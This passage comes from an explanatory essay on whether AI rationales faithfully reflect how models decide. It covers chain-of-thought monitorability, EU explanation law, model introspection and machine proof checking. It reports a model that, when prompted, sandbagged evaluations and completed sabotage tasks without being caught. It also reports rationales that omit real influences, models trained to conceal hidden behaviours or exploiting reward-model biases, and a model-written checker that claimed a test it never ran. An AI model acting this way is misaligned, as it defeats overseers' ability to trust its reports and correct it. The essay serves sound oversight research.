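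They measured such influences by comparing how often a model gives the right diagnosis with and without a fact about the patient. Suppose it is right 50 per cent of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it doesn't. The extra 10 points are 20 per cent of 50, so sex influenced at least 20 per cent of the correct answers. If only 1 per cent of the rationales for all the correct answers mention this influence, the rationales for at least 95 per cent of the influenced answers omit it.

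Bürger and colleagues used only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a written rationale, to make sure that the rationale was necessary. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of these correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent. The rationales almost never mentioned either. Sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, so a rationale can omit an influence even when there is no reason to conceal it.

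The two studies are compatible because METR's models needed many written steps to work on the clue, whereas a patient's sex can change a model's answer without any. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible when the model has to devote enough consecutive steps to it. If they are right, written reasoning will reveal elaborate plans better than it reveals simple prejudices.

Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can accurately predict some property of its behaviour, for example by reading its reasoning. Definitions vary, however. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning on whether a person can follow it and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A full mathematical proof would get the highest score for completeness even if the model had recalled the answer and written the proof afterwards.

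Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation, and sometimes complete assigned sabotage tasks, without being caught.

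OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol does. A model that can evade a monitor will not necessarily do so, but the results make clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence that nothing else influenced the answer.

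The case for trusting necessary reasoning also depends on how much a model can do without writing. Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers several times before producing the next word piece. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer see a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

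### Does it matter if the argument checks out?

There is a respectable case for accepting an unfaithful rationale if its premises are true, its steps are correct and its rules are reliable. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a scientist discovers an idea from how the scientist justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream neither supports that structure nor weakens the chemical evidence for it.

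On this view, the quality of an argument does not depend on where it came from. Babic and colleagues take a similar view of reliable models that nobody can explain, as do Cakar and Kristensson of arguments mined from finished reports.

The view is most convincing for a mathematical proof. If every step is valid, the theorem is true, however the proof was found. Some researchers therefore work on checking a model's steps by machine rather than on explaining the model. Arguments about loans and diagnoses, however, are defeasible (new information can overturn them), and a writer who starts from the conclusion can leave out every objection.

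Suppose a bank's model gives women lower scores than men. Whenever the bank refuses a woman, a language model searches her file and writes the best argument for refusing her. One applicant reads that she changed jobs recently and that people who have done so are more likely to miss payments. Both statements are true, and nobody could find a fault by reading her letter alone. But the bank lends to men who have recently changed jobs, and cites their steady incomes in its letters to them.

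The woman also can't rely on the letter to predict the bank's next decision. If she stays in her job for two years and applies again, the scoring model may give her another low score, and the language model will then give another true reason, such as her debts.

People who judge an argument without regard to its source can reply that its rule can be tested on other cases. If changing jobs is reason enough to refuse a woman, it should be reason enough to refuse a man with the same record. Someone could resubmit her application with only the sex changed. If the decision changed, that would show that her job changes weren't the bank's whole reason for refusing her, without anyone having to look inside the model.

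It is a good test, but it goes beyond judging the argument in the letter, because it looks for evidence of unfaithfulness by comparing the stated rule with the model's behaviour. It also requires someone to suspect that sex matters and to have permission to run the model, and the woman has only her letter. Unless the argument is conclusive, as a proof is, she needs a faithful rationale to contest the refusal or decide what to change before she applies again.

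### What European law asks for

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar complaint in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the customer had failed an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to obtain the result.

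The words "actually applied" support the view that a justification must be faithful. A sound argument for refusing the customer would not meet this standard if it had played no part in the assessment. A language model's own account of its decision would not be enough either, unless the company had some evidence that it was accurate.

The Court did not require a complete record of the calculation, saying that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company could instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. For example, an applicant might learn that she would have got the loan if she had owed €2,000 less. The company can verify such a statement by rerunning the assessment with the changed data, whatever kind of model it uses.

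A statement like this can be true and still leave out what matters most. The sentence about debt doesn't show whether the result would also have changed if the applicant had been a man. The ruling partly addresses this problem. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. Someone outside the company can therefore look for influences the customer didn't know to ask about.

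Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit or screen job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

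The AI Act originally set this right to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the kind of systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

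Article 86 does not expressly require an account of the model's internal reasoning. A loan officer who weighed a model's score against other evidence could explain her decision by saying how much the score counted and what else she considered. If she simply followed the score, any further reasons she gave would be an argument constructed after the decision.

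## Can a language model state the rules it has learned?

A bank's letter that cites a recent change of job explains one refusal. A statement such as "I refuse anyone who changed jobs in the past year" covers every applicant, so anyone who can run the model can test the statement's predictions on new applications. In the Hypotheses-to-Theories experiments, GPT-4 proposed rules about family relationships, and the program scored them against correct answers. A rule that a model states about its own behaviour must instead match the model's outputs, including its mistakes.

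### Testing a stated rule by prediction

Suppose a language model sorts short texts into positive and negative. When asked how it does this, it answers, "I label a text positive if it mentions an animal". It might instead label a text positive if it contains a word for an animal. The two rules give different labels to "She bought a new mouse for her laptop", which contains such a word but mentions no animal, and to "It purred and climbed onto her lap", which mentions an animal without using a word for one.

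The tester collects 200 fresh texts, works out what each rule predicts, and runs the model:

| Kind of text | Number | Stated rule | Rival rule | Model's positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and animal word | 90 | Positive | Positive | 88 |
| Neither | 106 | Negative | Negative | 3 |
| Animal word, no animal | 3 | Negative | Positive | 3 |
| Animal, no animal word | 1 | Positive | Negative | 0 |

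The stated rule matches the model's label on 88 + 103 = 191 texts, or 95.5 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for predicting "negative" every time. The rival rule matches on 195 texts, or 97.5 per cent, but the two rules differ on only four texts. If the model labelled such texts at random, it would match the rival rule on all four about one time in 16.

The tester therefore writes 100 texts on which the rules disagree, 50 of each kind. The model labels 46 of the texts like the one about the laptop positive, but only 6 of the texts like the one about purring. The stated rule matches the model's labels on 4 + 6 = 10 texts, and the rival rule matches them on the other 90. The stated rule predicted the model's labels well on ordinary texts, but the model was mostly responding to words.

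A rule that fits a model's behavior in tests could still be wrong. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) point out that a model that seems to look for the word "lizard" might instead look for "lizard" or "zyrpluk", a word they made up. The two rules agree on every input that a tester is likely to try. Ruling out all such alternatives would take a soundness proof, and even that would not show that the model reaches its labels by applying the rule.

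### Stating a rule when the examples are in view

Sherburn and colleagues built a set of tests called ArticulateRules from 29 types of simple rule, such as "contains the word W" or "contains a digit". The model receives a list of five-word inputs labelled true or false, and either labels a new input or states the rule. To check that the model has learned the intended rule, the researchers also alter inputs in 15 ways, for example by replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato".

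The table gives each model's average over the three rules it applied best. Guessing would score 50 per cent on every task except the last.

| Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Label ordinary inputs | 99.0% | 100% |
| Label altered inputs | 89.8% | 93.1% |
| Choose the rule from two options | 44.8% | 100% |
| State the rule in its own words | 7.3% | 71.9% |

GPT-3 could apply a rule without being able to state it. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) until it correctly labelled more than 90 per cent of both ordinary and altered inputs for ten rules. It still failed all 200 attempts to state them. Training it on correct statements of the other rules helped little, and it never correctly stated seven of the ten.

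Most of this work dates from before June 2023, so the scores describe older models. The design also has a limitation that applies to any model, because the labelled examples are in the prompt. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person needs only 16 of them to deduce any of the rules, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from the examples as a person would, without drawing on anything about how it labels inputs.

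### Stating a rule learned in training

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can state what it learned from training examples when they are not in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of the distance between a known city and a place called, for instance, "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement identified the place. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning allowed. The model named the right city, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to combine evidence it saw only in training.

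They tried other hidden structures too:

- **Functions:** The model learned to predict the outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. It could write correct definitions of most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones.
- **Coins:** The model saw the results of single coin flips. Its answers about a coin's bias were often wrong, but they were informative enough for the researchers to tell whether it had trained on a bias of 0.7 or 0.8 in 22 of 24 cases.
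- **Mixtures:** Each training example used one of two functions, and neither had a name. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but was poor at identifying the two functions, even from a list of options.

Of these, the mixtures are closest to an ordinary trained model, whose rules have no names. Here too, the model applied a rule much better than it could state it. The researchers marked each definition against the function that had generated the data, not against the model's own outputs. If that function was x + 14 and a model had mistakenly learned x + 13, it would still have passed by stating x + 14.

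### Reporting habits and preferences

In other experiments, researchers ask models about their own behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without describing it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one of these models, trained on code with security flaws, could state "The code I write is insecure".

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments with very small changes to a single layer of the network. Models described themselves correctly 100 per cent of the time when trained to prefer gambles and 85 per cent of the time when trained to write insecure code. For a game in which the model had to trick someone into saying a secret word, the figures were 66 per cent with one word and 56 per cent with another.

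They then added one fixed list of numbers to the original model's activations, without changing its weights. This produced correct self-reports about as often as the training had. An addition that favours risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The model could give this true answer without examining its own choices.

A more demanding test is whether a model can report how much each consideration counts. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented preferences for 100 characters, each making one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher total:

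score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's values for the five attributes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model used from 50 new choices per character, and separately asked the model to report its weights. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

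| Model and stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means about 55 per cent. Common sense can't explain these results, because the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also didn't see their choices when they reported the weights. Plunkett and colleagues still leave open whether the models introspected, because training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to describe itself that way.

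### Could an observer do as well?

People also give reasons for their choices that were not the causes, as psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977. A person or a model can guess the rule from its own behaviour, as an outsider would.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a model that correctly inferred its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. They consider this a minimal example of introspection. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later researchers gave a different model the same prompt and text, and it inferred the temperature just as well from clues in the text.

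A rule that a model infers from its past outputs can still pass a prediction test, and a user who only wants to predict the model may not care where the rule came from. But its origin matters for rare cases. If a bank's model treats applicants with a certain surname badly and that surname has not come up, neither the model nor an observer can discover the problem from past outputs. Only a model whose reports draw on its internal workings could reveal it.

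One test for such access is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that it does, even after they trained the other model on the first one's behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a competing explanation, that models predict similar models well and every model is most similar to itself.

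*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for both views. The researchers gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then trained a copy of it to predict whether and how the model's answer would change without the hint. They could check each prediction by deleting the hint. The trained copy was exactly right 83.4 per cent of the time, a Llama model with the same training 58.1 per cent, and the untrained Qwen model 8.9 per cent.

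In another experiment, they trained models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. The closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100, and Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2, a difference that could be due to chance. A much larger Llama model did no better. Similar internals seem to have mattered more than being the same model. The explanations could still be useful, but producing them doesn't require access that only the model itself has.

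### Rules that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had put the rule into the model themselves, but an auditor usually doesn't know what rule to look for.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They tested it on 56 other models that had hidden behaviours and had been trained not to reveal them. An AI investigator using the add-on identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent using the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success.

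The add-on was less successful at finding a general rule behind many behaviours. One model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the program that scored its answers during training. With the add-on, it reported exploiting 16 of them, compared with 2 without the add-on, but it never stated that it was trying to get high scores, so a reader would have had to infer that aim.

Behaviours already in the original model when the add-on was trained were also harder to find. For two such behaviours, 8 and 10 per cent of reports were correct, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the researchers introduced the same behaviours afterwards. The add-on also reports behaviours that the model does not have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original model, many reports described behaviours from the add-on's training examples.

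Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied a situation closer to an auditor's. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made for their own purposes. Fine-tuning can have side effects, such as making a customer-service model more willing to help with fraud. The researchers measured these effects with 1,523 harmful requests, then asked the models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in each category of harm. The table shows the share of correct answers when neither the model nor the category had been used to train the add-on.

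| Method | Qwen3-14B versions | Gemma 3 12B versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always give the commonest answer from the training data | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Train a classifier on the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ask the model with the researchers' new add-on | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking the models directly gave worse results than guessing at random among the three answers. The add-on helped the Qwen models, but for the Gemma models it barely beat giving the same answer every time. The researchers also chose the categories, so a model only had to answer questions about harms somebody had already thought of.

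Plunkett and colleagues' models also became better at reporting weights that nobody had instilled. For new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging, but common sense may account for part of the result. The models were using their ordinary assumptions about what the characters want, and an outsider might also do quite well by guessing that most people prefer a larger flat.

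A prediction test doesn't require anyone to know the true rule, so researchers can use it on ordinary models. They ask a second model to predict the first one's answers to altered questions, with and without the first one's explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations improved these predictions for every model it evaluated, on data such as heart disease records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviours and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that the original models' explanations did not help. Training the models to explain themselves made their explanations useful to weak predictors but harmful to strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

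Planted rules are also easier to state than many rules that a model learns by itself. Sherburn and colleagues chose rules that fit in a short English sentence. The welfare networks learned wrong pension ages and partly ignored some conditions, and a correct statement of what they did might take several pages. Any one-sentence rule that such a model gives will be wrong in some cases, however good its access to its own workings.

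## Can the steps of an argument be checked by machine?

Someone who can't tell how a model reached its answer may still be able to check each step of the argument it gives. Doing this by hand is slow, so researchers have written programs to do it. The most trustworthy of them, proof assistants, apply a small set of rules written by people. Other programs also apply written rules, but only after a language model has translated ordinary sentences into logic. Some checkers are trained models, so their verdicts also depend on learned rules.

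### From a bare answer to a proof

*Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* (Bowers and Ludäscher, 2026) shows how a sceptic can get better evidence from a language model by repeatedly asking for it. Bowers and Ludäscher asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether certain numbers were prime, settled on 474,397,531, and kept asking for evidence beyond the model's own assertion.

| What the model supplied | What a sceptic can verify | What the sceptic still has to trust |
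|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Nothing | The model |
| A one-line program that tries every divisor up to the square root | The program finds no divisor | The program is correct |
| A Pratt certificate | A few calculations | The theorem behind the certificate |
| A proof in the language Lean | Every step, by running Lean | Lean itself, and the wording of the formal statement |

Anyone can rerun the program, but its output is only as reliable as its code. The code gives the right answer here, but it would also classify 1 as prime, because there are no divisors to try for 1.

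A Pratt certificate for a number N lists the prime factors of N − 1 and gives another number a, the witness. It proves that N is prime if two conditions hold:

- a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N.
- For each prime factor p of N − 1, a^((N−1)/p) leaves some other remainder.

For N = 7, the prime factors of 6 are 2 and 3, and 3 is a witness. Dividing 3⁶ = 729 by 7 leaves 1, while 3³ = 27 leaves 6 and 3² = 9 leaves 2. These conditions ensure that the powers of 3 leave every remainder from 1 to 6, in the order 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. If a power of a witness shared a factor greater than 1 with N, every later power would share it too, and none could leave a remainder of 1. So no number from 1 to 6 shares a factor greater than 1 with 7, which means 7 is prime.

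For N = 474,397,531, N − 1 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and the model's witness was 46,305,020. Checking the five powers takes at most 280 multiplications, while the program needs almost 22,000 divisions. Bowers and Ludäscher suggest using a pocket calculator, though it would need to hold 18 digits. The saving grows quickly with the size of the number. Trial division of a 100-digit prime would take far longer than anyone could wait, but a computer could check a certificate for it almost at once.

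The certificate still depends on a theorem. When the sceptic questioned the theorem, the model first explained it in words, but the explanation could have contained a mistake. The model then wrote a proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean combines a language for writing proofs with a small program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows by one of a fixed set of rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the writer.

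However, Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. If someone defined "prime" to mean "odd", Lean would accept a proof that 9 is prime. A proof can also rest on an extra axiom that assumes the difficult part. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but a person has to read the list and the definitions.

### A legal argument with 92 links

Bowers and Ludäscher then tried the same approach on a lawsuit, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*. Deborah Laufer tested whether hotels complied with disability law, and the question was whether she could sue over a hotel's booking website when she had never meant to stay there. From 164 pages of legal briefs, the model built a graph of 40 arguments with 52 attacks and 40 supports between them.

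It also wrote a program to check the graph, which confirmed that all 92 links connected arguments that were in the graph. The program then printed a message that the order of the arguments in time was consistent, but it hadn't tested this. It had looked up which brief each argument came from without using the result. Its list of filing dates also wrongly placed a supporting brief before Laufer's own, which her lawyers had filed a week earlier. Bowers and Ludäscher print the code and invite readers to decide whether they can trust it.

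A better program could have tested the dates and searched the briefs for each quotation. But whether one passage really rebuts another is a question of law, and the model's output included a note that legal accuracy needed experts. The output also presented a count of 19 arguments against Laufer's right to sue and 21 in favour as a sign of a close case. The count covered only the arguments the model had extracted from each side's briefs, so another supporting brief could have changed the balance without making either side's case stronger.

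### Translating everyday reasoning into logic

Few everyday arguments are written in a formal language, so a program has to translate them before a solver can check them. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates each step of a model's reasoning into a logical formula, and the solver Z3 checks whether the formula follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, in a source document or in common sense. If it can't find one that works, the system rejects the step.

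Their example is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The document grants it to children under 21 who live with a parent:

1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob." The question supplies this as a premise.
2. "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." This doesn't follow from the first step, so the language model adds a premise: a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.
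3. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies." This follows from the document's rule.
4. "Therefore, Charlie qualifies." This follows from the other three steps.

A wrong translation can pass the same check. Suppose the document had contained only the sentence "A child qualifies only if they live with a parent". That makes living with a parent necessary but not sufficient for qualifying. If the language model translated it as "every child who lives with a parent qualifies", Z3 would confirm that Charlie qualifies, because Z3 receives only the formula. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee that the original reasoning or its premises are correct.

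People also make mistakes about what a formula implies. Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15", the system would have detected a contradiction with the premise about age. But that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and a 14-year-old satisfies both. Z3 would detect that the step does not follow, but it would need another premise, setting a minimum age, to detect a contradiction.

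The table shows the results for reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with stated rules | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| Biomedical research | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 79% |

Passing the check was good evidence that the answer was right for the puzzles, but it made little difference for the biomedical questions. Most of the reasoning failed the check in all three sets, usually because the system found no support for a step, although most of the answers were correct. These figures don't measure how often the translations were right, because a model can reach a correct answer through reasoning that the system has mistranslated.

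When Feng and colleagues let the model revise the rejected reasoning, the share that passed rose to 60, 33 and 25 per cent in the three sets, but the accuracy of the answers changed by less than two percentage points in each. The revisions may also have made the reasoning clearer.

An earlier system, Explanation-Refiner, sends explanations translated into formulas to a theorem prover and uses its error messages to repair them. According to *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024), syntax errors in the formulas often kept the prover from building a proof. On one set of school science explanations, three of the models could refine only 3 to 5 per cent. A later version, described in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), made fewer errors in its formulas. On another set, it needed an average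 of 3.0 rounds of repair, down from 4.31.

Fixing syntax errors lets the prover check more arguments, but errors that change a formula's meaning are more dangerous. A syntax error stops the prover, whereas translating "only if" as "if" leaves the formula well formed, so no error message prompts a repair.

### What a Lean proof settled for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced the same problem on a larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI put them in a public repository with a procedure for revising them, as it explains in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems.

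About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 with a proof and 216 without.

For results without a machine-checked proof, the evidence is the manuscript and experts' assessment of it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the withdrawals. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised another 14. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the error, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

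The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Experts can't read them all quickly. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

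A Lean proof keeps mistakes like the sign error out of the formal argument, but it doesn't show that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians wanted solved. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed this match.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, but in that case Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

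OpenAI had been more thorough in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean proof for every result. Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows, so the proofs could not establish whether the results were new or who deserved the credit. According to Scientific American, a key step in one of the results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI seemed to overlook in its first announcement.

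An unpublished proof is even harder to assess. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Checkers that are trained models

When an argument has no formal version, another language model can review it. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about the October release, described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". Either the result or the model's verdict may be wrong, and it is hard to tell which without a record of how often the model judges such proofs correctly.

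One kind of learned checker, an entailment model, takes premises and a conclusion and estimates whether the conclusion follows. One part of Entailer did this for its entailment trees. Another kind, a step-scoring model, takes a solution up to a given step and estimates whether that step is correct. Developers usually train it on solutions in which people or other programs have marked the wrong steps.

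VeriCoT also includes a learned checker, a language model that judges whether the added premises are acceptable. It approved 87 to 96 per cent of the premises that came from the source texts and 84 to 93 per cent of those from common sense. Feng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the premises are good. But the approval rate doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, because a judge that approved every premise would score 100 per cent. Measuring accuracy would require premises already known to be acceptable or unacceptable.

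Even an accurate step checker can let many bad arguments through. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The checker catches 80 per cent of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one. If all these errors and misses are independent:

- The chance that every step is correct is 0.95^10, or about 59.9 per cent.
- The chance that the checker rejects a given step is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the chance that the argument passes is 0.96^10, or about 66.5 per cent.
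- The chance that it passes with at least one wrong step is the difference, about 6.6 per cent.

Out of 1,000 arguments, about 401 would contain an error. The checker would reject 335 of these and pass the other 66, so about one in ten of the arguments it passed would contain an error. If it also rejected 5 per cent of correct steps, it would reject about 240 of the 599 arguments without errors.

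Independence matters most when developers add a second checker. If it also catches 80 per cent of wrong steps and its misses are independent of the first checker's, about 13 of the 1,000 arguments would pass both with an error, compared with 66 if it is a copy of the first and misses the same errors.

A checker is more likely to approve a false premise if it learned from much the same text as the model that wrote the argument, because the two may have the same false beliefs. The extreme case is a model that checks its own premises, as Entailer did with its false premise about desert plants.

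A checker's average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose the checker catches 80 per cent of the mistakes that researchers plant, such as a changed number, but only 20 per cent of those that a similar model makes naturally. In the same example, 306 of the 401 bad arguments would pass.

### Who checks the checker?

Relying on a learned checker requires its own argument. In Toulmin's terms, the datum is that the checker passed a step, and the warrant is that steps it passes are usually correct. The checker learned its rules from data, so this warrant needs backing, just as the original model's rules did. A second model could check the checker, but its rules would need backing too, and this regress can continue for as long as each new checker is also a learned model.

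Proof assistants end the regress of checking the checker early. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, could contain a bug, but its rules are written down, people can inspect them, and other programmers can write their own checkers for the same proof. A flaw that let the kernel accept an invalid proof would call into question every proof that depends on it, so many people have a reason to look for one.

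Researchers who use learned checkers can reply that a checker needs a good record, not a proof that it is always right. They can measure that record by testing the checker on arguments whose errors they already know. If it catches all the errors in 60 fresh arguments, its miss rate is 5 per cent or less, with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as for a mined rule. The test should include mistakes that models make by themselves as well as planted ones.

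Finding those mistakes takes expert work, at least in research mathematics. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, without expert review, it was hard to establish whether its answers to ten research problems were correct. After experts commented, the company thought at least five were likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. One attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

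The other reply is that checking an argument may be easier than producing one, so a checker can be reliable even where the writer isn't. Pratt certificates are a clear example, and Bowers and Ludäscher expect the same to hold for argument graphs. It holds for the graph's structure. Confirming that 92 links had arguments at both ends was much easier than extracting the arguments from the briefs.

But a defeasible argument can also fail because of an objection that the graph leaves out, and looking for missing objections may be as hard as writing the argument. Bowers and Ludäscher propose using a language model to look for gaps by asking standard questions for each type of argument, though they have yet to build and test the full system. For an argument from precedent, one question is whether the new case is relevantly similar to the old one. Asking such questions can reveal that an argument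 is incomplete, but somebody still has to judge the answers. Laufer's lawyers, for example, argued that her case was legally indistinguishable from an earlier one on housing discrimination, and the hotel's lawyers disagreed.

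## Can people judge arguments they could not have produced?

Even with a machine checker, a person may have to decide whether one lawsuit resembles another, and may know far less about the cases than the system that wrote the argument. In *Human arguments and AI control*, on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks more generally whether a system can reach conclusions that it can't convincingly justify to someone else. He assumes that developers train the system to make its explanations as compelling as possible, so the listener can't count on honesty or a wish to help.

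Christiano suggested studying this with people first. In his proposed experiment, physicists help an undergraduate predict the result of a new experiment, but they care about neither the student nor the truth. The student has little time and controls only what the physicists are rewarded for. A reward scheme succeeds if the student's predictions are nearly as good as those the physicists would make if they cared. In one simple scheme, the student asks one physicist for an answer, asks another to argue against it, and rewards whoever is more persuasive. Christiano thought this would be easier than the real problem, because human experts tend to stay polite, may be poor at deception, and think in familiar ways.

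There is good reason to expect a gap between experts' judgments and the arguments they can give for them. Clancey's physicians often couldn't justify rules they followed, and they weren't trying to mislead anyone. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, suspect that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident much more often than they can write out an argument for that confidence in steps a layperson could verify.

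### Following one disputed path

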